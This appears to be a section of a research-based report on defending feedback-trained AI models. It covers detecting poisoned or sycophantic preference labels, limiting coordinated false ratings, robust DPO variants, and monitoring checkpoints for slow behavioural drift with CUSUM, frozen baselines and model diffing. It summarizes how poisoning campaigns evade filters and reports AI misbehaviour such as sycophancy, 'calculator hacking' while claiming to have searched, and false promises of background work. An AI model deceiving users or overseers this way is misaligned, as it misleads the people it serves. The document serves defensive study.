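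A coin toss would score 50% in the top two rows, so influence estimates clearly carry information. They are still too weak to use as an automatic filter. Catching 80% of the sycophantic labels would mean flagging more than half of the dataset, and only about one flagged record in 16 would have a reversed label. (The bottom row follows from the rates that Min and colleagues report and the number of labels they reversed.)

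The method is more useful for deciding what people should read first. The team applied it to the original dataset, without any reversed labels, and had reviewers check the 100 records that looked worst in the length test. The reviewers judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. Reviewers with limited time would find more than three times as many errors by starting with the flagged records than by choosing records at random.

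At the same false alarm rate, influence estimates also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked which reply was more helpful. Both models are now old, so a current one might do better.

For 100,000 comparisons, preparing and compressing the records' slopes took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences took another 92 seconds. Compression reduced the storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Most of this work is done only once per model, so checking the same records for another behaviour is quick. At this speed, a million comparisons would take between four and five days, and even 100,000 took more than twice as long as one of Cursor's five-hour training cycles. Using more computers would shorten this, since each record's slope can be calculated separately.

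A trusted set of 50 comparisons was enough for accurate detection, but the set has to resemble the training data. When the team took the trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the chance of ranking a reversed record above an honest one fell to 62%. A developer would need to renew the set as users' questions change.

The same calculation can also help bring a less skilled rater into closer agreement with an expert who has audited only a small sample. In a simulation, an expert labelled 432 pairs of responses and a less skilled rater labelled 8,218. Influence estimates identified which of the second rater's labels conflicted most with the expert's, and using them to adjust that rater's priorities raised the agreement between the two by 15.8%. This was easier than it would be with people, because both simulated raters saw the same qualities in every response and differed only in how they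 weighted them.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) gives similar reasons for caution. It calls the approach promising, but the approach needs so much computation that it was tested on only one small dataset. The paper also examined a less compute-intensive method that compares slopes directly and leaves out H, as the two-feature example does. This method was better at finding helpful records but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, which are the ones that matter here.

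Self-influence is a related measure that needs no trusted set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the extent to which giving a record more weight reduces the model's error on that same record. Mislabelled records tend to score high because nothing else in the data supports them. But the paper's test changed 10% of the labels at random, and a poisoning campaign is not random. Two hundred ratings that all praise the same claim support one another, so each would probably score lower than a single careless rating.

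Min and colleagues did not test a deliberate attack either. Their reversed labels imitated raters with a simple bias, and the researchers knew which bias to look for. An attacker's goal is harder to guess, and a trusted set about answer length would not help detect manipulated feedback about a brand.

### Why filters miss false preferences

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters, all from image recognition research, on their own poisoned comparisons. In image recognition, poisoned examples often stand apart from the rest. One kind of filter, spectral filtering, removes records whose internal representation in the model lies far out along the main direction of variation. In the language models, the poisoned records did not separate from the clean ones this way, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked.

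Grouping records by the slope of their loss worked no better. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned records had one to five records each, so removing them would have changed little.

The team also tried removing the 10% of records with the highest loss, on the theory that false labels are hard to learn, but this missed most of the poison. Removing the records with the lowest loss caught about 60% of it in one case, where the attacker had used a clean model's scores to choose the most effective examples, but failed when the examples were chosen at random. Even 60% may be too low. If 5% of a dataset is poisoned, the poison that remains would be about 2% of the data, and in the same study 0.5% was enough to produce harmful responses.

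Baumgärtner and colleagues also conclude that poisoned preferences are hard to detect, because their planted replies, which mentioned a chosen company or group, were close in wording and meaning to the replies that people had preferred.

That argument applies to individual replies, but the planted replies were more distinctive as a group. On the annotators' data, the KL divergence between the word frequencies of planted and preferred replies was 0.27, compared with 0.15 between preferred and rejected ones. All 2,000 comparisons that the team added, more than 4% of the enlarged dataset, mentioned the same target. Counting names would have shown a sharp rise for an otherwise rare one, so a count by subject might well expose an attack that is hard to detect by filtering individual records.

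False preferences are hard to spot individually because honest people disagree so much. Min and colleagues had two researchers use the same definition to rate the sycophancy of 100 responses from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at only 0.62. A single vote for the more flattering reply could come from an attacker, a user who liked the tone, or someone who misread the question, and the record would be identical in each case.

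Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean reward models agreed with about 72% of honest labels, so a filter that discards every record the model disagrees with would have removed more than a quarter of the honest data. On the Reddit data, the clean model agreed with 80% of the main kind of planted comparison, which ranked a planted reply above one that people had rejected. The filter would have removed a smaller share of these false comparisons than of the honest ones. Apart from the advertisement it contained, a well-written planted reply really was better than many rejected replies.

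The rule would have done better against comparisons that taught the reward model to avoid the wrong sentiment. On the Reddit data, the clean model agreed with only 20% of these comparisons, because the attacker had ranked replies that people rejected above fluent ones.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, notes a similar gap in common filters, which select preference pairs by how clearly one option wins, by text quality and by variety. These criteria are unrelated to whether a pair is poisoned. A newer approach is to examine what a reward model responds to internally. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find the preference records that most affect the reward model's safety judgements. This could help with harms that the developer can name in advance.

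Attackers can change their methods once they learn what a developer checks, so checks that catch known attacks may miss new ones.

### Caps, quarantine and weighting

A developer who cannot identify every false rating can still limit their influence by capping the number of ratings each account can contribute. For example, the developer might accept one rating per account on each subject, including an obscure one where ten honest users have rated answers.

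| Source of the false ratings | Ratings submitted | Ratings accepted | False share of accepted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account giving 100 ratings | 100 | 1 | 1 of 11, or 9% |
| 100 accounts giving one rating each | 100 | 100 | 100 of 110, or 91% |

The cap almost completely stops an attack from a single account but has no effect on one that uses a hundred, so its value depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. Spammers created Gmail accounts by the thousand, which is discouraging. Counting feedback only from paying customers would make an attack more expensive, but it would also exclude all free users.

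To cover both rows of the table, the developer could limit how much all the ratings on one subject can together change the model until someone has audited a sample of them. But the model would then learn more slowly about anything that suddenly becomes popular for good reasons.

Quarantine means holding new feedback for days or weeks before training on it. In that time, the owner of a hijacked account may report it, and a burst of ratings may become visible. Users may also discover that an answer they liked was wrong, as with the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Waiting is useful only if someone checks the records or updates the ratings in the meantime.

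Quarantining feedback conflicts with fast loops like Cursor's, which rely on reactions to the current version of the model. After a week in quarantine, feedback in a five-hour loop would be about a model 33 versions old. A developer could still train on it with a method that tolerates old data, but would lose much of the benefit of a fast loop.

Weighting gives more influence to accounts that have proved reliable. Let r be the share of an account's audited ratings that match the trusted answer. If raters choose between two answers and make their mistakes independently, the best weight for each vote is

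ln(r / (1 − r))

An account that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one that is right half the time gets zero. One vote from the 90% account counts about as much as five from the 60% account.

Measuring r is difficult. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of matching at least eight of ten audited ratings, and so looking much more reliable than they are. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, most people would never give ten ratings. The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is not true of a group of accounts with a common owner.

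Developers can also limit how much manipulated data in one stage of training affects another. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a reward model trained on clean data mostly did not select planted replies while they were rare. They recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning examples. A company that uses the same thumbs-up records for both loses this protection.

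### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Some training losses allow for mistaken labels. If every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, a developer can train on

[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss the true labels would have given. It suits careless clicks, which are spread roughly evenly across the data.

This correction does not suit an attack on one subject. In the earlier example of 50 false labels and 10 honest ones on the same choice, ordinary training makes the reward model favour the false option 83% of the time. If 5% of all labels are false, the correction assumes that 5% of the labels on this choice are false too. It therefore treats the majority as right and raises the figure to 87%.

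Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a version of DPO for labels that an attacker has deliberately chosen to reverse. It builds on their earlier finding that, in a simplified form of DPO, reversing a given label has a constant effect on the slope of the training loss. The size of that effect is

s = β × ‖v‖

where v is the difference between the features of the two replies and ‖v‖ is its length. Reversing the label turns v around but leaves its length unchanged. The developer can therefore calculate how much damage each label could do without knowing which labels are false.

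The method, called Trim-K, ranks all comparisons by s and removes the K highest before training, without checking whether their labels were true. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight the higher they rank.

The guarantee holds only if the policy's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, training stays within a limited distance of the reference model, and the attacker has reversed no more than K labels. It therefore fails if the developer sets K too low, but setting K too high discards honest data unnecessarily. The method's advantage is that it needs no trusted sample.

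In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained with ordinary DPO on the true labels, so lower is better. When the attack targeted the comparisons with the largest possible effect, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K.

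This attack was close to the best case for the defence, because the attacker reversed the 48,000 highest-impact labels and Trim-K removed the 48,000 highest-impact comparisons. If both used the same ranking, as the description suggests, the defence deleted every false label, and the remaining 0.018 comes from losing the honest information in those comparisons.

Trim-K and the softer version had a much smaller advantage over ordinary DPO against a second attack, which aimed at a particular target policy. In this test, all three methods included a penalty for moving the weights away from the reference model. Ordinary DPO reached 0.130, the softer version 0.123 and Trim-K 0.118, an improvement of 9% at most.

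Across three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. At lower rates, the loss of honest data and the bias from the penalty could do more harm than the attack would have done. Most of the successful attacks on preference data described earlier poisoned 5% or less, so the defence helps most at rates that attacks are unlikely to reach.

Trim-K's guarantee limits the damage from any attack of the assumed size, but it does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, K is 100, the top 100 comparisons each have an impact of 2, and the next largest has an impact of 0.5. Without any defence, 100 reversed labels can shift the average slope by at most 100 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.020. With Trim-K, reversed labels among the remaining comparisons can shift it by only about 0.005, but the formula allows for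 a further shift of up to 0.025 from removing honest data, for a total of 0.030. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not rank the methods.

These experiments trained a simple model on fixed numerical descriptions of text, and their tests of more flexible policies were only preliminary. Yang and colleagues showed earlier that reversing a label has the same constant effect in a separate reward model if that model is linear. The effect on the policy, however, depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

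Methods like Trim-K are called corruption-robust because they guarantee a limit on the effect of a given amount of false data, whatever the attacker's motive. A strategyproof method addresses motives: it ensures that nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want.

The median is the simplest example. Suppose five users say how warm a chatbot's tone should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average, which is 5, the user who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by claiming to want 10. The same claim has no effect if the developer uses the median, which stays at 5.

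The median also limits what a few false accounts can do. If ten accounts that all demand the maximum are added to 100 honest ones, the median moves only from the middle of the honest answers to about the 55th lowest. But more than 100 false accounts would control the result, so the developer again needs to know that each account belongs to a different person. Tone on a single scale is also an unusually simple case, because a chatbot's behaviour has many aspects, and people who care about several at once may still gain by exaggerating.

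### The cost to users with unusual opinions

Most of these defences treat unusual feedback as a warning sign, but honest people can give unusual feedback too. Speakers of a regional dialect, for example, might all favour answers written in it. They would rate a subject that few others rate, agree closely with one another and often disagree with the trusted raters, much as a coordinated campaign would. If the dialect speakers matched the auditors on half of the audited comparisons, the weighting formula would give their votes a weight of zero, even though each had answered consistently and sincerely.

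In a study by Min and colleagues, people checked the 100 most suspicious records in the original data. They judged 38 labels to be correct and called another 15 ties, so deleting all 100 records would have removed nearly as many correct labels as false ones.

Correcting labels can also make a reward model less accurate for some annotators, because the trusted set determines whose preferences count as errors. After the team reversed the labels that looked most harmful, the reward model's accuracy rose by up to 14% on comparisons where annotators had preferred the shorter reply, but fell slightly where they had preferred the longer one. The longer reply had won 57% of the comparisons in the validation data, so accuracy fell on the more common preference.

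Sending flagged records to a reviewer instead of deleting them would reduce the harm, especially if some reviewers come from the groups that the checks flag most. A developer could also compare how often each check rejects feedback across languages or regions, but doing the same for religious or political groups would require personal information that many users would rather not give.

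## Detecting slow change in behaviour and tracing its cause

Some bad feedback will get past the checks on the data, so developers also have to monitor the model. If they compare each new checkpoint only with the one it replaces, they can miss a slow shift because the change at each update may be too small to notice. They can catch it by keeping a frozen baseline, which is an old checkpoint stored unchanged with its recorded outputs, and comparing those outputs with every later checkpoint's responses to the same fixed set of prompts, called a probe set.

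### Comparing with last week or with the start

In the twelve-week example, an unwanted product recommendation starts in 1% of responses and gains 0.3 in log-odds every week. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 probe responses from each week's checkpoint and counts the bad ones. Two samples from the same model also differ by chance, typically by about one standard error. For shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n responses, the standard error of the difference is

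√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

A developer who raises an alarm when a difference exceeds three standard errors gets a false alarm in about one in 370 comparisons. The table shows the expected differences and a running total called CUSUM, which the next subsection explains.

| Week | Bad responses expected in 1,000 | Difference from last week (standard errors) | Difference from frozen baseline (standard errors) | CUSUM |
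|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 22.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 251 |
| 12 | 270 | 2.9 | 18.1 | 1,047 |

The expected difference between consecutive weeks stays below 2.9 standard errors for all twelve weeks, even though more than a quarter of responses are bad by the end. The expected difference from the frozen baseline reaches about 3.5 standard errors by week 4. Real counts vary around these expected values, so in week 4 a comparison with the baseline would raise an alarm about 70% of the time, and a comparison with week 3 would raise one about 3% of the time.

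A large baseline sample is worthwhile because the developer measures the baseline once and uses it for months. An unlucky sample would distort every later comparison in the same direction. Using 10,000 baseline responses instead of 1,000 raises the expected difference in week 4 from 3.5 to 3.9 standard errors.

A frozen baseline becomes harder to use as it ages, because the comparison also picks up every change the developer intended, so developers will eventually want a newer one. If they replace it automatically after each release, they are again comparing each version only with the one before it. It is safer to replace the baseline only after people have reviewed the total change since the old one, and to keep the old one as well.

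### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Testing each week separately wastes information, since several slightly high counts in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio for week t)

The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how probable the week's count would be at a bad rate the developer wants to catch, divided by how probable it would be at the normal rate. With a normal rate of 1% and a bad rate of 3%, each bad response adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10, and each good one adds ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204. A week with k bad responses in 1,000 therefore adds

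1.119k − 20.41

This is positive when k is at least 19. If every week produced exactly the expected number of bad responses, week 1 would add −5.4 and week 2 would add −0.2. Because negative totals are reset to zero, the total would stay at zero for both weeks, then reach about 6.7 in week 3 and 22.6 in week 4. Without the reset, a year of clean weeks would build up a large negative total, which a new problem would first have to cancel.

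The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If the model has not changed, the chance that the total climbs from zero to h before falling back is at most e^(−h), so the average time between false alarms is at least e^h weeks. With a threshold of 5, that average is at least 148 weeks. If the total follows its expected path, it reaches 5 in week 3, and with random variation the chance of an alarm by week 4 is above 95%. With a threshold of 10, the minimum average rises to about 22,000 weeks, and the expected path reaches the threshold in week 4.

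These guarantees assume that the normal rate is 1%. If it was 2% all along, the total would grow by about 2 a week and soon raise a false alarm. A test designed to detect a rate of 3% will rarely raise an alarm if the model's rate rises from 1% to 1.5% and stays there.

The choice of bad rate matters most when growth starts slowly. Under the plain policy gradient described earlier, the behaviour takes about 43 weeks to go from 1% to 2%. A CUSUM designed for 3% would start to accumulate evidence only around week 39, while one designed for 2% would start around week 26. Developers can run both with little extra work, since they use the same responses.

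*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed models with alarms of this kind, which date back to Page's 1954 work on industrial inspection. The article proposes a framework but does not test it on a model. Xie also warns that interactions with real users depend on one another, because people adapt to earlier answers. Fresh responses to a fixed probe set avoid much of this problem, but a CUSUM computed on live traffic would need a higher threshold than the simple formula suggests.

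### Many tests and continuous checking

A developer will want to track more than product recommendations. Testing 200 behaviours each week at the 5% significance level would produce about ten false alarms a week even if the model had not changed. To correct for this, the developer can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the alarm threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.7. The expected difference from the frozen baseline then crosses the threshold in week 5. For CUSUM, adding ln(200) = 5.3 to each threshold keeps the overall false-alarm rate within the same limit, and the alarm on the expected path moves from week 3 to week 4. Slow contamination can still be detected among this many tests, but about a week later in this example.

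Repeatedly testing a sample as it grows also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance is about 19%. A sequential test allows continuous checking without this increase.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a test on the idea of betting. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the current model behaves differently from the baseline. Both models answer the same prompt, a scoring program rates each answer for some behaviour such as toxicity, and the wealth is multiplied by

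(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the two models, and ε is the amount of change the developer will tolerate. If the true difference is within the tolerance, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every batch of answers and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

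The team tested this on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to remove its safety training and saved ten checkpoints along the way. With at most 2,000 answers, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer answers for larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The tolerance suits a feedback loop because every update is supposed to change the model somewhat. But it has to apply to the total change since the frozen baseline. A tolerance of one percentage point relative to the previous checkpoint would allow a total change of twelve points over twelve updates.

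Richter and colleagues compared fixed pairs of models. A steady drift would be harder for their test because the bettor loses money while the drift is within the tolerance and has to win it back later. Starting a new test for each checkpoint avoids carrying over those losses but brings back the problem of running many tests. CUSUM handles drift that starts late better because its running total never falls below zero.

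### How precise a probe set is

All these calculations treat the 1,000 responses as independent, but a probe set often contains several wordings of the same question, and a model that answers one badly tends to answer the others badly too. Kaplan (2026) found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that this could triple the variance of a comparison. In the twelve-week example, triple the variance would shrink the week 4 difference from 3.5 standard errors to 2.0, and the alarm would come in week 6. Adding new questions to the probe set therefore helps more than rewording existing ones.

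Kaplan checked the measurement before using it to look for drift. Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their fine-tuned versions answered the same probes twice, and a third model classified the answers. One set of probes tested whether a model declines resources or access its task doesn't need. With 30 such questions in six wordings each, two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about three percentage points. For the probes to detect a change 80% of the time, it had to be at least about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, because it then gave the desired answer nearly every time. For Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, the change had to be at least 6.5 to 11 points.

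Detecting changes in rare behaviours requires far larger samples. According to Kaplan, a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Any finding of no change should therefore include the largest change the test could have missed.

A better judge would have added little precision, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The judge's consistent mistakes also tend to cancel when the same judge scores both versions, unless they hide the changed behaviour altogether.

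An average over many behaviours can hide a large change in one. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for turning down unneeded resources fell by about 18. In a later test with new questions, that drop was 12 points.

Kaplan found that reasoning can hide the effects of harmful fine-tuning. When three-quarters of the fine-tuning answers were harmful, Qwen's score on unneeded resources fell by about one point with reasoning switched on, too little to detect. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than a version trained only on correct advice. Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the difference. The training examples contained no reasoning, which may be why the change affected direct answers most.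 Feedback on answers that follow reasoning might produce a different pattern. The experiment used deliberate fine-tuning of small models, so it does not show how much reasoning would hide such changes in a live feedback loop. Testing with reasoning both on and off is a simple precaution, since many products let users or operators change the setting.

### Making probes resemble real use

Probe sets also miss changes because their prompts differ from what users write. Public sycophancy tests missed changes for this reason in the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replayed real ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated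 graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared replay with the company's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among behaviours that both methods covered and whose rate changed by at least half after release, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The older tests did so in 7, which is about chance. When asked, a copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the older test runs as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations.

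Replay was less reliable for exact rates. In one behaviour, which the team calls calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. Replay predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes this error and most of the other large ones to differences between the simulated environment and the product.

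Replaying the same stored conversations through every checkpoint gives a developer a realistic probe set, but the set will slowly go out of date as people find new uses for the model. The developer therefore also needs to run recent conversations through both the frozen baseline and the current model. Each replay covers only one reply, and some harm takes several turns to develop. Anthropic tests each new Claude model over whole scenarios with Petri, a set of tools in which one model interacts with the new model and another judges the transcripts.

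### Changes that affect few users

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in half of its responses to 2% of users and never with anyone else. The overall rate of harmful responses is then only 1%. A random sample of 1,000 responses includes about 20 to the affected users, of which about 10 are harmful.

If similar-looking responses already make up 1% of everyone's conversations, the overall rate rises only from 1% to about 2%, or 1.8 standard errors in a comparison with the baseline. In the same sample, the change is very clear if the developer looks at the group separately instead of averaging it with everyone else. About 10 of the group's 20 responses are harmful, while at the normal rate three or more would be harmful in only about one in 1,000 such samples.

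For a milder change, the group's sample is also too small. If the rate in the group rises from 1% to 5%, the 20 responses will contain about one harmful one, which proves nothing. Sampling 1,000 responses from this group alone, before and after, gives an expected difference of 5.3 standard errors. The developer can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's result by its share of users:

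overall rate = 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.08%

This method, called stratified sampling, requires developers to know which groups to sample, but the model may respond to clues they would not think to choose. In the same simulations, it responded to a liking for red or blue. Developers could start with language, topic, product settings and signs of distress in the conversation. OpenAI was able to trace ChatGPT's goblin habit after finding that it was concentrated among users of one personality setting.

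A developer can also create artificial groups by attributing the same request to different invented users, such as one who mentions having friends to consult and one who calls the chatbot their only confidant. If the gap between the answers grows from one checkpoint to the next, the model is learning to treat these users differently. This method avoids collecting sensitive information about real people, but it finds only differences that the invented descriptions trigger.

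Computers can search many groupings automatically, but this means running more tests, so the threshold for detecting a change must be higher. With 1,000 groups, it rises to about 4.1 standard errors. A change that affects 50% of a group's responses would easily exceed this threshold. The 5% change would usually exceed it too, but only with hundreds of responses from the group.

### Changes nobody thought to test for

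CUSUM and stratified sampling require the developer to choose a behaviour to count. To find changes in other behaviours, a developer can have a language model compare two checkpoints' answers to the same prompts and describe any differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on 1,000 real chatbot prompts. One model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a model summarized each group as a claim, such as "one version uses more tables". A judge then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

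The method found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team's counts confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method also worked on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that this model gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but in those cases it identified the right model every time.

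The method failed on a model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume that its user was female. Few of the prompts gave the model a reason to reveal the assumption, and none of its answers stated it. Comparing outputs can reveal only behaviour that the prompts elicit. It would be sensible to add prompts about relationships, money and health when testing a model that learns from people's approval.

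For slow contamination, the comparison should again be with an old model. If a behaviour appeared in about three more responses per 1,000 after a week, those would be too few to form a recognizable group. After months the behaviour would be easier to find, though the list of changes the developer intended would also be longer.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, proposes a way to make small changes visible sooner. It calculates how training changed the model's preference for each possible next token, multiplies the change and generates text from the exaggerated result:

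amplified scores = scores after + α × (scores after − scores before)

In the twelve-week example, the first update raises the unwanted behaviour from 1.0% to 1.3%. If a single token decided whether the behaviour appeared, amplification with α = 10 would raise the behaviour's log-odds by a further 3.0, and it would appear in about 21% of the amplified responses. Amplification exaggerates harmless changes just as much, so people still have to decide which changes matter. Goodfire describes its results as preliminary.

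Developers can also compare the models' internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this approach to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests over the course of training. Internal measurements can show a change before it affects behaviour, but they also shift in response to harmless training. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice did not make Qwen's answers worse, but it moved the model's internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

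Counting words takes much less compute, so a developer can do it on all traffic. Suppose a word that appears in one response in 10,000 becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did in ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 responses, the count would rise from one to about three. In a million responses, it would rise from 100 to 275, or about nine standard errors, which is enough to stand out even when the developer tracks 50,000 words. The developer then has to check whether users had started using the word more themselves.

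### Complaints, expert testers and outside monitoring

Users notice problems that no test covers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether the chatbot had contributed. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. In one, it kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. Grouping the findings also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although the language models judging the conversations had not been told what to expect.

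This method is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood. It found some problems that users had not noticed, but only in conversations that had already become unpleasant for some reason. A developer who trains on user approval therefore also needs to examine conversations that went unusually well.

Expert testers can recognize flattery, and some of OpenAI's partly did so before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI later promised to give such judgements more weight and to consider adding an opt-in testing phase for users. Slow change is harder for testers to notice because people who use every version get used to each small step. If testers compare unlabelled answers from the frozen baseline and the current model, they do not have to remember how the old model behaved.

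People outside the company usually cannot run old checkpoints, but they can record a model's outputs over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities that some services return with each token. They sent the letter "x" every hour and requested one token in reply. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes. They reportedly contacted four providers, but none confirmed the details of any change.

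Such a signal shows that something changed, which may be the model or only the hardware, but not whether behaviour got worse. It adds little for a model that its developer updates every five hours. Chauvin and colleagues' live monitoring also compared each day with the next and reported only jumps that were large relative to recent variation, so it could miss a steady drift. They suggest exploring CUSUM as an alternative. Outsiders who keep their early recordings can at least compare later ones with them.

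### From an alarm to its cause

Something other than a change in the model can trigger an alarm. The developer should first have the same judge rescore the baseline's recorded answers, because a change in their scores would mean that the judge has changed. The baseline and current models should then answer again on the same servers, with the same standing instructions and reasoning settings. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results varied by up to about three percentage points between servers, which is as large as some of the changes a developer would be looking for.

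Changes in what users ask are easy to confuse with changes in the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the standing instructions may account for some of this. Running the earlier and later models on prompts from both periods separates the two kinds of change, as in this invented example.

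| | January's prompts | June's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| January's checkpoint | 1.0% bad | 1.4% bad |
| June's checkpoint | 4.6% bad | 5.0% bad |

Changing the checkpoint adds 3.6 percentage points with either set of prompts, and changing the prompts adds only 0.4. The change of checkpoint therefore accounts for most of the rise.

The next step is to find out when the behaviour began. If it appeared suddenly, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the history that cannot contain the change, and repeat. This takes about eight tests for the 144 checkpoints that a five-hour loop produces in thirty days.

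Gradual growth has no such sudden break, so the search would find the checkpoint at which the behaviour crossed some chosen level, which may be weeks after the cause. The developer can estimate when the growth began by plotting the log-odds instead of the percentage and extending a straight line backwards. In the twelve-week example, the log-odds are −3.4 in week 4 and −2.2 in week 8, a rise of 0.3 a week, so the line reaches the original −4.6 in week 0. This works only if the steps were roughly equal. The developer can confirm the starting point by collecting more responses from the stored checkpoints. Telling week 1's rate of 1.35% from the original 1% takes about 15,000 independent responses from each, which is practical for one or two checkpoints but not for all.

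A developer who knows when the behaviour changed can search only the feedback, reward changes and other data introduced into training during that period. The developer can then compare the rewards given to responses with and without the behaviour, as OpenAI did for goblins. It is better to compare versions of the same response that differ only in whether the behaviour is present. The developer should check each reward signal separately.

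The size of the difference also helps to trace the cause. With weekly resets and β = 0.1, the growth in the twelve-week example implies a reward advantage of about 0.03, so a measured advantage of 0.001 would be far too small to explain it. The cause might then be examples that the model imitates or data that never receives a score, like the broken tool calls that Jackson and colleagues found in Composer's training. With DPO or KTO, the developer can instead compare how often users approved of responses with and without the behaviour, and use influence estimates to find the records the model learned it from.

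A suspicious reward or set of records is still only a likely cause. To test it, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the change and train it twice, once with the suspect data and once with the same amount of clean data, keeping everything else the same. The clean run is needed because training has side effects of its own. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A developer who compared a contaminated model only with the original would have blamed the bad data for this drop too.

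The developer should also train each version more than once with different random starting points, since a single pair of runs can differ by chance. If the behaviour disappears only in the versions without the suspect data, that is good evidence that the data caused it. If it persists in both, the developer has to look for another cause. Causes can also act together, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o, so the developer may need to remove two suspected causes separately and then together.

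A method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a research site, compares the internal features of checkpoints of the same model across different fine-tuning runs, to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of changes in the model. Researchers have used it to find the features behind planted backdoors, but it has not been shown to work on biased user feedback.

### Why a rollback can fail

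Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest way to limit harm, and the frozen baseline helps to choose which one. The last version before people complained may already be partly contaminated. In the example, going back from week 12 to week 8 would still leave 10% of responses bad.

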